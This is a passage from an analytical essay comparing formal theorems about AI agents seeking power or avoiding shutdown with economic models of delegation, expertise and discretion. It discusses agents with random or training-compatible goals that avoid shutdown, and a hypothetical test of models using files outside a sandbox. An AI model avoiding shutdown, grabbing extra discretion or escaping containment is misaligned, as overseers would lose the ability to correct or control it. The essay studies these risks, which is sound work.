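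The second possibility is more plausible, and it is the same problem that arose when dividing the policy interval into hundredths. Relabelling treats each state as a separate thing that an agent might want. If an agent values all of Dreamland equally, swapping the reward of one Dreamland state with that of a state outside Dreamland produces a goal the agent could not have had. This objection applies less to Tarsney's argument about survival, because that argument relies on inclusion rather than counting states.

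Thorstad's third objection is that relabelling is "motivationally inert", meaning that an agent acts on the goal it has and relabelled versions of that goal don't influence it. In his example, an agent in the eight-state environment values shutdown at 3, two states on the left at 2, two on the right at 1 and the remaining states at 0. It shuts itself down, even though most relabelled versions of its goal lead elsewhere. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, shutdown is the only best choice in 321 of the 1,680 distinct relabellings, or about 19%.

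The number of relabelled goals that favour power-seeking would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad doubts that it could. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those values swapped is possible, but it wasn't mere luck that Thorstad didn't become that person. More crimes to choose from would quickly increase the number of relabellings that favour crime, but wouldn't make him more likely to become a criminal.

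Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that their definition of "most" weights every relabelling equally, although some may be more likely than others. They also say that one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only "in the absence of prior information", and that such information exists because designers usually try to specify good rewards. They still worry that a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

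Tarsney replies that ignorance can be a reason for concern. If the first superintelligent agent had a 50% chance of seeking power, that would be more than enough reason to worry, and a more precise estimate would hardly matter. But he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he allows that they may be predictably disinclined to seek power.

Thorstad's third objection shows that the share of relabellings can't be read as the probability that a particular system will seek power, but it doesn't show that this probability is low. He is confident in his own values because of what he knows about how people acquire values, and the corresponding question for an AI system is how training shapes its goals.

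### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and asks what would follow. He assigns a value to every world, or complete way things could turn out. The values are independent draws, each equally likely to fall a given distance above or below a common average. An act is "convergent" if the agent has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n acts, so an act can be convergent even if most goals favour something else. In the eight-state example, going right was best for 47% of goals, which is above the one-in-three threshold for three actions.

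Gallow finds that the odds are even in a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences. With more than two acts, there is a bias towards those that leave less to chance, at least if the agent's desires follow a normal distribution and no world can result from more than one act.

For example, suppose that one act leads to a single world for certain, while each of two others leads to one of four worlds with equal chances. Under Gallow's assumptions, the certain act is best for about 40% of desires and each of the others for about 30%. Averaging over four worlds makes extreme expected values less common for the uncertain acts, so the certain act is more often the best of the three and also more often the worst. Gallow also shows that each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being best, so no act is very unlikely to be best when there are few. With three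 acts, the minimum is 1/4.

He finds two further biases when an agent makes several decisions in a row. The agent is biased towards keeping its present desires, because it would probably serve them less well if it came to have different ones. It is also biased towards acts that leave it more choices later. If one act leads to a single world and the other to a choice between two worlds, an agent with random desires takes the second act with probability 2/3, just as the corridor robot tends to go where there are more exits.

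Neither bias holds for every goal. An agent that only wants to press a certain button has no reason to preserve that desire if pressing the button would change it. An agent that only wants to bring somebody milk as soon as possible would waste time by collecting resources first.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. These may give an agent more choices in one situation and fewer in another. According to Thorstad, Gallow suggests that even disempowering humanity might close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

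Gallow's results seem to conflict with Tarsney's claim that survival gives more power than death because Gallow and Tarsney describe the agent's choices differently. Tarsney assumes that a living agent can reproduce the outcome of its own death by doing nothing. In several of Gallow's results, every world includes the act that led to it, so two acts can never lead to the same world, and the worlds one act can lead to never include those another can lead to. Which description is better depends on whether an agent would care about the difference between being dead and being alive but idle.

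Gallow also distinguishes between something being useful to have and being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because the money isn't worth the time it would take. The same distinction applies in Gailmard and Patty's model. More discretion never hurts a zealot who already has it, but whether she should work for it depends on the effort of learning, the pay she gives up and the chance that she keeps her job. This question has an answer in the model because the model specifies all three. For an agent with random desires, even the claim that acquiring resources takes little sacrifice is an assumption about what the agent wants, since a sacrifice is something it would rather avoid.

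### What does training do to goals?

Gallow questions his own starting point because a system trained for a particular task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other possible desire.

Turner raised a different doubt in his 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that a system trained with rewards need not learn to pursue reward. He repeated this point in the critical note on his earlier post.

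Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, made an early attempt to bring training into the theory. They assume that training gives the agent some goal, which may differ from the reward its designers used. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions in the training states are the best available. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

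Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. They assume that it can't return from there to any state it saw in training. Swapping rewards among the new states therefore doesn't change how well a goal fits the training data, so a training-compatible goal remains training-compatible after any such swap.

The proof compares shutdown with a state the agent can revisit. Let V be the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. Suppose V = 2, shutdown is worth 5, and the other state is worth 2 per visit. The agent shuts down because 5 is more than the 4 it expects from the other state. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 2 and the other state is worth 10 in total, so the agent stays on. The same reversal occurs for any such state with V above 1,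 provided that rewards are positive. If there are n of these states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set, which is 99% when n = 99.

A more patient agent has more such states. If the agent can stay in a state once it arrives, V is above 1 for states up to 22 steps away when γ = 0.9 and up to 459 steps away when γ = 0.99.

This result answers the objection that training rules out most goals, but only by restricting the count to a region where training has no influence. Krakovna and Kramar's simplifying assumptions include this separation and a uniform random draw of the agent's goal from the training-compatible set. They note that CoinRun fits the first assumption, but it fits the second badly. The CoinRun agent had only seen levels with the coin at the end, so when the coin was moved, a random goal would have given it no particular reason to run there.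 It apparently did so because it had learned to favour something that the old and new levels had in common. If a trained system carries its goals into new situations in this way, its behaviour there depends on which features it has learned to favour, and these can't be identified by counting relabellings.

The result also depends on how often the agent collects the reward for being shut down. In Turner and colleagues' environment, an agent that is switched off keeps collecting the reward of the shutdown state forever. Krakovna and Kramar let it collect that reward only once, while other rewards can accumulate, which biases their setup against shutdown.

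Thorstad is more optimistic about training. He argues that the systems known to have learned the wrong goal were very simple, such as one that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. A language model trained on text about nearly every subject can explain why that would be a mistake. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, it answered no. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do during a task when breaking a rule would help it succeed.

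Behavioural tests are more informative, but a difference between two systems can be hard to interpret. Suppose testers place two AI models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain them, and one uses files from outside the sandbox in far more scenarios than the other.

Such a gap would suggest that the options available to a system don't determine how often it will use them. It wouldn't show that the two models have different goals, because models with the same goals could differ in how well they recognise a boundary or in whether they think somebody is testing them. The test would also measure the share of scenarios, whereas the theorems concern the share of goals, so even a high rate would neither confirm nor refute a claim about most goals. Gailmard and Patty's legislature can infer that an official who turns down better pay is a zealot, because their model allows only two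 types of official and specifies what each would do. Nobody has a comparable list of the goals that an AI model might have.

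## Do more options make an agent learn more?

Suppose the state of the world is −1 or 1 with equal probability. An agent picks an action and loses the squared distance between the action and the state. It can learn the state before acting, but then it loses an additional 1.5.

If only −1 and 1 are available, an informed agent loses nothing. An uninformed agent is wrong half the time and loses 4 whenever it is wrong, for an average loss of 2. Information is therefore worth 2, and the agent acquires it. If the action 0 is also available, an informed agent never uses it, but an uninformed agent can use it to limit its loss to 1. Information is then worth only 1, so the agent stays uninformed.

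| Available actions | Loss without information | Loss with information | Value of information | Does the agent learn? | Agent's payoff | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes | −1.5 | 0 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No | −1 | −1 |

The agent prefers the larger set of options, but a principal who has the same tastes and doesn't have to put in the effort to learn prefers the smaller one, because it gives the agent more reason to learn. For example, a bridge inspector who can only close a bridge or leave it open has a strong reason to find out whether it is safe. If she can also impose a weight limit, she has less reason to.

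If an agent chooses well, extra options can't make it worse off, whether or not it is informed. But the value of information is the difference between the informed and uninformed payoffs, which can shrink even when both payoffs rise. Extra options encourage learning only if they raise the informed payoff by more than the uninformed one.

According to *The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility* (Merkhofer, 1977), information is worth no more to an agent with restricted choices than perfect information is worth to an agent with unrestricted choices. This limit holds if the restrictions leave available the action the agent would choose without information, but it fails in the example above, where they remove that action. *The Determinants of Information Value* (Hilton, 1981) concludes that features of the decision setting do not consistently raise or lower the value of information.

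### Forbidding the compromise

*The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) showed that a principal may want to forbid compromises even if she and the agent agree on the best action in every state. Its introductory example has three states in a row, with probabilities of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, and one suitable action for each. Each party gets 0 if the action suits the state, −4 if it is one step off and −16 if two steps off.

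With all three actions available, an uninformed agent takes the middle one and expects a payoff of −3, while an informed agent gets 0. If the principal bans the middle action, the uninformed agent expects −7. The informed agent expects −1, because no permitted action suits the middle state. The ban therefore raises the value of information to the agent from 3 to 6.

The ban has a drawback here, since even an informed agent would sometimes use the middle action. Suppose that learning costs between 3 and 6, so that the agent learns only under the ban. The joint payoff of the principal and agent is then −2 minus the cost of learning, compared with −6 if the agent stays ignorant. The ban therefore raises the joint payoff if learning costs less than 4, and the principal can compensate the agent with a fixed payment. Szalay compares this to a criminal trial in which the judge has no compromise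 verdict and must acquit if she finds the evidence insufficient to convict.

In his main model, the state can be any number in an interval, and both parties want the decision to equal the state. The principal first commits to a set of permitted decisions. The agent then chooses how much effort to put in, which determines the probability that it learns the state exactly. If it fails, it learns nothing. Pay can't encourage effort, because the agent is infinitely averse to income risk. An agent that is free to choose any decision puts in too little effort, since it ignores how its knowledge benefits the principal.

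Szalay proves that the best permitted set is the whole interval, possibly with a gap in the middle. The gap is symmetric around the decision that matches the average state, which an uninformed agent would choose. To encourage effort, the principal has to make being uninformed worse for the agent, and removing the decisions nearest the average does this. Also removing decisions further out would hurt only an informed agent.

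For example, let the state be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the gap run from −h to h. An uninformed agent's average squared loss is 1/3 + h², and an informed agent's is h³/3.

| Half-width of the gap, h | Loss without information | Loss with information | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.396 | 0.005 | 0.391 |
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.042 | 0.542 |
| 1 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |

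The gap always forces an uninformed agent to move a distance h from its preferred decision, but an informed agent has to move only if the state falls inside the gap, and then usually by less than h. When only the two extreme decisions are left, information is worth three times as much as when the agent can choose freely.

But the principal also suffers when the agent fails to learn and has to take an extreme decision. A small gap is therefore worthwhile only if the agent already succeeds often and would respond to further encouragement. With one of Szalay's cost functions, an agent who cares about the decision as much as the principal does must already succeed more than 86% of the time for a small gap to be worthwhile. The principal also does best with no gap if the agent cares very little about the decision, because the principal would then lose too much by inducing effort.

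In one of Szalay's examples, where the state is uniformly distributed, the best gap removes only about 4.5% of the possible decisions. By a calculation from his formulas, this raises the agent's chance of success from 93.05% to 93.16%. The best gap is larger when the middle states are unlikely. If 99% of the probability lies on the two extreme states, it removes about 17% of the decisions. If the middle states are even less likely, it removes every decision except the two extremes.

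These results depend on the principal committing to the ban. If the agent fails to learn the state, both parties would then like to lift the ban, and an agent who expected this would have less reason to try to learn it. Szalay therefore applies the model to cases such as courts, where the principal can't rewrite the rules for each decision.

They also depend on the absence of monetary incentives. In a second version of Szalay's model, the agent's pay can depend on what it reports, but not on how well the decision turns out. The principal then lets an agent who admits ignorance take the middle decision, but pays it less.

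A principal can encourage an agent to learn by banning intermediate options and also by allowing more extreme ones. Szalay notes that the second effect occurs in his model and that Holmström had found it earlier. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) combines the two effects in a model where the agent prefers higher decisions than the principal does. If this bias is small, the best set of permitted decisions excludes those close to what the agent would choose without learning anything, and its upper limit is higher than it would be for an agent who was already informed.

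In the earlier example of Holmström's model, adding options at the top and removing options in the middle both encourage the agent to learn. The state was uniform between 0 and 1, the agent's bias was 1/4, and the principal's best ceiling for an informed agent was 3/4. An uninformed agent would choose 3/4 even if the ceiling were raised to 1, so the higher ceiling helps only an informed agent, in high states. It raises the value of information from 0.042 to 0.078. Removing the decisions between 5/8 and 7/8 then raises it to 0.092.

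Ball and Gao find that the principal should sometimes even permit an isolated decision that both parties consider too high in every state. The agent uses it only after learning that the state is very high, when the next-highest permitted decision is much too low. An uninformed agent would not choose it, so permitting it makes learning more attractive.

### Which added options make information more valuable?

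Szalay's principal knows the agent's initial beliefs and how it can learn. In *Making Information More Valuable*, Whitmeyer (2026) asks which changes to a decision make information at least as valuable as before, for every initial belief and every experiment (any source of information, such as a medical test).

A belief assigns a probability to each state. Let V be the agent's best expected payoff at each belief before the change, and V̂ its best expected payoff after the change. An experiment can change the belief, but the average of the possible new beliefs must equal the old one. The value of the experiment is the average best expected payoff at the new beliefs minus the best expected payoff at the old one.

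Whitmeyer proves that the change makes information at least as valuable in every case exactly when V̂ − V is convex. A function is convex if its average over several points is never below its value at the average of those points. The belief before an experiment is the average of the possible beliefs after it, so convexity means that the change improves the payoff, on average, at least as much after the experiment as before it. If V̂ − V is not convex, there are two beliefs for which the change improves the payoff more at their average than it does, on average, at the beliefs themselves. An experiment that leads from that average to one of the two beliefs is then less valuable after the change.

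In the opening example, let p be the probability that the state is 1. The expected payoffs are −4p from action −1, −4(1 − p) from action 1, and −1 from action 0. Adding action 0 helps the agent only if p is between 1/4 and 3/4, and it helps most at p = 1/2, where it raises the expected payoff by 1. The improvement rises and then falls as p increases, so it isn't convex in p.

Adding 0 can also make an experiment more valuable. Suppose that p = 0.35. Adding 0 reduces the value of learning the state exactly from 1.4 to 1, but it raises the value of a weaker experiment, which moves p to 0.2 or 0.5 with equal chances, from 0 to 0.1. With only −1 and 1 available, the agent can do no better than choose −1 whatever the weaker experiment shows. With 0 available, it can choose −1 at 0.2 and 0 at 0.5.

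For a single added action, Whitmeyer gives a simpler test. The action is *refining* if it is best at some beliefs, and the same old action was previously best at all of those beliefs. If the agent has finitely many actions, a new action that is best at some beliefs makes information more valuable in every case exactly when it is refining.

This is because each action's expected payoff is linear in the agent's belief. If the new action replaces only one old action, the improvement is the larger of zero and the difference between two linear functions, so it is convex. If it replaces each of two old actions at some beliefs, it removes a point where the agent used to switch between them, and information that helped the agent choose between the two loses value.

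Whether an action is refining depends on which actions the agent already has. Adding 0 to {−1, 1} and adding 1 to {−1, 0} both produce {−1, 0, 1}. In the first case, the new action replaces both old actions at some beliefs, and it halves the value of learning the state at even odds. In the second, it replaces only 0, and it doubles that value from 1/2 to 1.

Whitmeyer's own example is a doctor with a patient who has injured a hand. It may be sprained, broken with the bone in place, or broken with the bone displaced. At first, the doctor can do nothing, which is best for a sprain, or put on a cast, which is best for a break. An insurer then considers covering one more treatment:

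- **Surgery** is best only if the doctor is confident that the bone is displaced. She would otherwise have used a cast, so surgery is refining and makes information more valuable. (One sentence in the paper has surgery replacing the choice to do nothing, but this doesn't fit the payoffs.)
- **Stretching and exercises** help with a break, though they are worse than rest for a sprain. They are a reasonable choice when the doctor is unsure, so they replace both doing nothing and the cast. A test that shifts her beliefs only slightly may have been useful before, but now she would prescribe exercises whatever it showed.

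Information becomes more valuable if an insurer or regulator adds several actions that would each be refining on their own. Whitmeyer shows that other combinations have this effect only when the payoffs happen to fit together exactly.

### Can removing options make information more valuable?

Whitmeyer proves that removing useful actions cannot make information more valuable for every belief and every experiment, unless it removes all the actions that were useful before. Suppose one useful action remains and another is removed. The removal doesn't change the agent's expected payoff at beliefs where the remaining action was best, but lowers it at beliefs where the removed action was uniquely best. An experiment that could move the agent from the first kind of belief to the second is therefore worth less after the removal. If the agent had only two useful actions and loses one, all information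 becomes worthless.

Whitmeyer explains that this is compatible with Szalay's result that banning intermediate actions encourages learning, because the two results answer different questions. Szalay's principal can adjust the ban to the agent's initial belief and to its one method of learning, which reveals either everything or nothing. Whitmeyer's condition has to hold for every experiment and every cost of learning, so it fails if even one experiment loses value.

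In the example with p = 0.35, banning 0 raises the value of learning the state exactly from 1 to 1.4 but makes the weaker experiment worthless. The ban may therefore help a principal who knows that the agent will learn everything or nothing, but it would not help one who expects the agent to run the weaker experiment.

Szalay's effect doesn't require an experiment that reveals everything or nothing. He reports that a wider gap also encourages effort if the state and the agent's signal are normally distributed and effort makes the signal more precise. Better information then makes the agent less likely to want a decision near the average. However, he couldn't determine the best permitted set in that case.

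Adding options is more likely to encourage learning when the agent's initial belief is fixed. If the new options don't change which action the agent prefers without information, they can't reduce the value of any experiment, because the agent's expected payoff without information stays the same and its expected payoff with information can't fall.

Even so, an agent with more options may choose to learn less, because it compares experiments with each other as well as with learning nothing. Suppose that the actions are −1, 0 and 1, the odds are even, and learning the state exactly costs 0.9. The agent can also pay 0.1 for a signal that is right three times in four. With only these three actions, the signal is worthless, because 0 remains as good as any other action whatever the signal indicates. Exact information is worth 1, so the agent pays for that instead.

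If the actions −1/2 and 1/2 are added, the agent would still choose 0 without information, and exact information is still worth 1. But the weaker signal is now worth 0.25, because the agent can choose an action partway towards the more likely state. The agent's net gain is now 0.15 from the signal and 0.1 from exact information, so it switches to the signal. Whitmeyer uses a similar case to show that adding options can make every experiment at least as valuable as before and still lead the agent to learn less.

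### Why discretion encourages expertise in Gailmard and Patty's model

In Gailmard and Patty's model, the interval has no gaps, so increasing D only adds policies beyond its two ends. Additions of this kind encourage learning.

Their Lemma 3 doesn't quite establish this. It implies that the gain from expertise can't fall as D rises above the official's ideal point b, because a novice's payoff is constant in that range. Below b, a novice also benefits from extra discretion, and the lemma doesn't show whether an expert benefits more.

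The comparison is easy to make when losses equal distances, as they do in the model. A novice with D below b always chooses the upper limit. Raising the limit reduces her loss if the shock turns out to be less than b − D and increases it otherwise. An expert uses the higher limit only when it helps her, and she also benefits from a lower limit at the other end when the shock is above b + D. Each small increase in D therefore raises the gain from expertise at the rate

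Pr(ω > b − D) + Pr(ω > b + D),

which is never negative, so expertise never loses value as the interval widens.

The same conclusion holds for partial information, although neither paper derives it. At any belief, the benefit of raising the upper limit slightly is the larger of zero and the expected gain from moving the policy up. That expected gain is linear in the belief, so the benefit is convex. The same is true at the lower limit, and the sum of many such small benefits is also convex. Widening an interval therefore meets Whitmeyer's condition if there are finitely many possible shocks and the official's loss rises at a constant or increasing rate with distance. The interval needn't be symmetric, but it can't have gaps.

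The effect of discretion on learning also depends on who gets it. Gailmard and Patty's condition for learning allows for the possibility that a novice replaces an expert who leaves. If newcomers have more discretion, a successor who shares the expert's aims can advance those aims better even without expertise, so the expert has less reason to learn the job and stay.

Suppose ω is uniform between −1 and 1, b = 1, one potential official in five is a zealot, and tenure is perfectly secure. Outside jobs pay 0.1 more, and experts who stay get D = 2. A zealot will then bear a learning cost of up to 0.9 if newcomers get no discretion, but only up to 0.575 if they get D = 0.5. (The legislature wouldn't choose these limits, since an expert with D = 2 and b = 1 serves it worse than a clerk with no discretion.) Although an official's expertise is more useful when she has discretion, giving her successor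 discretion can make that expertise less necessary.

### From valuing options to becoming competent

Agents that tend to value options will not necessarily tend to become competent. Gailmard and Patty's zealots do both, but their learning depends on the kind of options that discretion adds and on a legislature that gives experts at least as much discretion as newcomers. The power-seeking theorems assume neither of these conditions.

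The agent in the opening example values options but becomes less competent when it gets them. It would give up as much as 0.5 in payoff to have action 0 available, and would then stop learning the state. It values the action because the action makes learning unnecessary, so its willingness to give up payoff for the action doesn't imply that it will learn more.

Turner and colleagues' theorems assume that an agent already knows how its environment works and which state it is in, so their result that agents tend to favour larger option sets doesn't show whether an ignorant agent would spend effort or resources on learning. Tarsney's result on free information is more relevant, but free information is worth accepting even if it is barely useful. When learning takes effort or resources, the agent has to weigh them against the value of the information, which extra options can raise or lower.

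Some kinds of power remove the need for information. Whitmeyer points out that if a new action is better than every old one in all circumstances, the agent will take it whatever it believes. For example, an official who can install a barrier that automatically closes a bridge whenever it becomes unsafe no longer needs to predict when that will happen. Similarly, an agent with absolute power in Tarsney's sense may have needed expertise to gain that power, but once it can bring about its favourite outcome with certainty, further information can't improve the result.

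## How much power does an agent get when someone else grants it?

In Turner and colleagues' theorems, an agent has the same options whatever its goal. A legislature, however, considers what an official would do with her options before deciding how many to allow. For any b between 0 and 1, the earlier example with a uniform shock between −1 and 1 shows how much discretion she gets and how much more she would like. The calculations use Gailmard and Patty's payoffs but don't appear in their paper.

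### The best grant for the principal

A novice still gets D = 0. If the legislature gives an expert discretion D, up to 1 − b, its expected loss is

(1 − D)²/2 + bD.

The term (1 − D)²/2 is the loss from shocks so large that she reaches a limit. The term bD is the loss from all other shocks, after which she delivers exactly b. Increasing D reduces the first loss at the rate 1 − D and increases the second at the rate b, so the legislature does best at D = 1 − b.

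The expert would like D = 1 + b, because no shock could make her want a policy beyond 1 + b. Her expected loss is b² at D = 1 − b and zero at D = 1 + b. She would take the extra discretion if doing so imposed a separate loss on her of less than b², and the legislature's expected loss would then rise by b²/2.

| Ideal point b | Discretion granted | Discretion wanted | Value of the grant to the expert | Her gain from taking the rest | Legislature's loss if she does |
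|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.469 | 0.0625 | 0.03125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

As b approaches 0, the expert's unmet gain and the legislature's possible loss shrink to 0, while the value of the grant approaches its maximum. An expert who shares the legislature's aims therefore values discretion highly but has no reason to take more than she gets. All the experts in the table prefer wide discretion to none, so we can't infer the size of the conflict from that preference.

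The expert gains twice as much from the extra discretion as the legislature loses. Just above D = 1 − b, a little more discretion barely hurts the legislature and benefits the expert by b per unit. If both parties measured their losses in money and the expert could pay for the extra discretion, any price between b²/2 and b² would leave both better off. Delegation models usually rule out such payments.

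An expert who does whatever she wants always produces the outcome b, so the legislature loses b. With a novice who has no discretion, it loses 1/2. If b is below 1/2, the legislature is therefore better off with an expert it can't restrain than with a novice. If b is between 1/2 and 1, it wants the expert only if she stays within the limits, so it would have no reason to encourage her to learn if it expected her to break them.

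### What makes a grant last?

An expert has already made the effort to learn by the time the legislature sets her discretion, which is the hold-up problem. With b = 0.25, however, she doesn't need to trust the legislature to grant her D = 0.75, because taking that discretion away would raise the legislature's own loss from 0.219 to 0.5.

A promise of anything above D = 0.75 does require trust. Suppose that expertise is useful for one period and that acquiring it lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5. Before subtracting that 0.5, an expert gains 0.469 at D = 0.75 and 0.516 at D = 1 compared with a novice without discretion, so the agent would learn only if she expected the wider limits. The legislature would be willing to promise D = 1, since it would lose 0.234 with an expert, compared with 0.5 with a novice. But once she had learned, it could reduce its loss by 0.016 by cutting D back to 0.75.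 If she foresees this, she won't learn, and the legislature loses 0.5.

If the same situation recurs every period, the promise may become worth keeping. Suppose officials permanently stop learning once the legislature breaks its word. By breaking it, the legislature saves 0.016 once but loses an extra 0.266 in every later period. It therefore keeps the promise if it values a loss next period at least 1/18 as much as the same loss today.

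Job security raises a separate problem of trust. Gailmard and Patty treat the probability of keeping a job as outside the legislature's control, so tenure in their model doesn't depend on a promise. They also point out that tenure affects the legislature's reasons for rewarding expertise, because the legislature benefits from an experienced expert only if she stays. Under patronage, therefore, officials who learn less get less discretion, which gives them even less reason to learn.

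### Future authority as a reward

In *Power dynamics in organizations*, Li, Matouschek and Powell (2017) examine a relationship that relies entirely on promises of this kind. A principal has the formal right to choose a project in each period. An agent knows which projects are available and recommends one. The agent's favourite is always available, but the principal's is available only some of the time, and she can't tell when. If the agent recommends his own favourite, she doesn't know whether he is being selfish or her favourite was unavailable.

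To take an example that meets the conditions of their model, suppose that each party gets 3 from their own favourite, 2 from the other's favourite and 0 from a default project. The principal's favourite is available half the time. There are four ways to share authority:

| Arrangement | What happens | Principal's average payoff | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralization | The principal always chooses the default | 0 | 0 |
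| Restricted empowerment | The principal accepts only her own favourite and otherwise chooses the default | 1.5 | 1 |
| Cooperative empowerment | The agent recommends her favourite when it is available and his own otherwise | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Unrestricted empowerment | The agent always gets his own favourite | 2 | 3 |

The principal likes cooperative empowerment best, but the agent gains 1 each time he falsely claims that her favourite isn't available. She therefore makes his future payoffs depend on his recommendations. If he currently expects an average of 2.5 per period and both have a discount factor of 0.9, recommending her favourite raises his expected average from the next period on to 2.556, while recommending his own lowers it to 2.444. The difference exactly offsets the 1 he would gain today, so he has nothing to gain by lying.

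These rewards and penalties accumulate. In the example, if the agent recommended the principal's favourite six times in a row, his expected average would rise above 2.9, and he might then get unrestricted control forever. If he recommended his own favourite seven times in a row, it would fall below 2, and he might then be permanently restricted. Li and colleagues prove that the cooperative phase always ends and that the arrangement that follows is permanent. If the parties are less patient than in the example, that arrangement may also be centralization.

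The agent can lose power through bad luck, since the principal's favourite project may be unavailable for several periods. Two identical firms can therefore end up with different distributions of power. Both possible endings in the example are worse for the principal than cooperation was. She accepts unrestricted empowerment because it still gives her 2 per period. If she overruled the agent, both could refuse to implement any project, and she would get nothing.

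Payments could change this outcome. In an earlier version of the model, from the 2014 draft *The Burden of Past Promises*, sufficiently patient parties can cooperate forever if the principal pays the agent a bonus whenever he chooses the option she likes best. But the agent must pay for his position in advance. If he lacks the money, the principal does no better with bonuses than with promises of control, and sometimes does worse.

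Powell uses the model to explain why Sears kept its mail-order catalogue running into the early 1990s, even though analysts had argued for years that the money should go to its shops. According to Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017), the catalogue division had earned so much power through past success that the company's leaders could no longer overrule it. This can happen in the model because a principal may have to honour an old promise even when everybody can see a better project. But one company's history is weak evidence, and managers might also have kept the catalogue out of habit or because closing it was expensive.

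An agent's authority can also shrink over time. In *Repeated delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2020), a principal relies on an agent to judge investment projects. The agent would like to adopt all of them, while the principal benefits from good projects but would rather do nothing than adopt a bad one. In each period, she either freezes adoption or lets the agent decide, and she rewards the agent for restraint now by allowing some bad projects later. In the best equilibria for the two parties, the agent inevitably loses autonomy. Lipnowski and Ramos suggest that organisations therefore earn less revenue at a higher yield as they mature.

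The two models differ in how permanent control would affect the principal. In Li and colleagues' model, she gains something even from the agent's favourite project, so she can credibly promise to approve it forever. Suppose instead that good and bad projects are equally common, and that she gains 1 from a good one and loses 2 from a bad one. If the agent adopted everything, she would lose 0.5 per period on average. She could avoid this loss by freezing adoption, so she couldn't credibly promise the agent permanent control.

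A principal who can't commit to future limits may even give the agent full discretion from the start. In Wenhao Li's *Full Discretion is Inevitable* (2023), the principal sets limits in each period, and the agent can either choose a permitted project, which ends the game, or wait. If the agent is patient enough, the principal imposes no limits, probably because the agent would rather wait for wider limits than accept narrow ones, and the principal can't promise to keep the limits narrow.

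An agent's power also depends on rivalry and specialisation. In a model by Delgado-Vega and Schneider (2024), two agents compete for power, and the principal first tries to exclude the one whose views are further from her own. If that agent gains power anyway, she lets him keep more of it in return for moderate policies. *Dynamic Delegation* (Fershtman, 2017) finds that a principal can assign every project to the best-suited agent only if the agents aren't too specialised.

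In the models of Li and colleagues and of Lipnowski and Ramos, the agent already has the information that the principal needs, and she rewards him with future authority for using it in her interest. In Gailmard and Patty's model, discretion rewards an official for acquiring the information. The first two models support the claim that authority can serve as a reward, but they don't show that it would lead agents to acquire expertise.

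### When other agents affect the options

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper about AI systems that support managers' decisions, notes that theories of delegation assume the organisation sets the limits on its agents and can revise them. It adds that this control can weaken if a system draws up the options and describes the trade-offs between them, because the system may then have real authority even though managers still sign off on every decision.

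Turner and colleagues' framework describes one agent in an environment with fixed rules for what follows each action, and has no separate party that sets limits. Those rules can include a legislature that gives every expert D = 0.5, but not one that gives each expert D = 1 − b, because that limit changes with the agent's goal. If a principal knows the agent's goal and adjusts the options to it, swapping rewards also changes the options, so the theorems' comparison no longer works.

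The effect is visible in the average over ideal points when b is uniform between 0 and 1. If every expert has D = 0.5, the average expert loses 0.281. If each has D = 1 − b, the average discretion is still 0.5, but the average loss rises to 0.333 because the widest limits go to the experts who need them least. A principal who doesn't know b can't adjust the limits to it, so the theorems' method applies again.

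Jacob Stavrianos and Turner extended POWER to games with several players. A player's POWER is then the average, over goals, of the best payoff that player could get if the others kept to their strategies. As a result, players have less POWER in total when everyone plays well. For example, in a game where two players each show heads or tails, one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0. If both always show heads, either could win against the other's strategy, so their POWER adds up to 2. If both choose at random with equal chances, neither can expect more than 1/2, and the total falls to 1.

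This follows because each player's best available payoff is at least as high as their actual payoff, and the actual payoffs always add up to 1. The result applies to games where one player's gain is the other's loss, and delegation is only partly like that. Raising an expert's discretion from 0 to 1 − b benefits both parties, the expert by (1 − b²)/2 and the legislature by (1 − b)²/2. Raising it further to 1 + b benefits only the expert. Her POWER increases in both cases, so an increase in one agent's POWER doesn't by itself show that another party has lost anything.

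Edouard Harris's POWERplay software (2022) calculates POWER in small simulated grid worlds, including some with more than one agent. These calculations can show whether two agents' interests conflict in a particular grid, but the result depends on the goals and strategies the researcher assigns to them.

### When does an agent gain by leaving the decision to a human?

An agent may be better off with less control if another party knows something useful. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied in 2017, a robot is considering an action whose value, U, it doesn't know. It can take the action, switch itself off for a value of 0, or leave the choice to a human who knows U and wants the same thing as the robot.

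Suppose U is uniformly distributed between −1 and 3, like the benefit of regulation in the earlier example of Stephenson's model. The human blocks the action whenever U is negative, so leaving the choice to her raises the robot's expected value from 1 to 1.125, the same increase that research gave the agency. The robot gets the same information through the human's decision.

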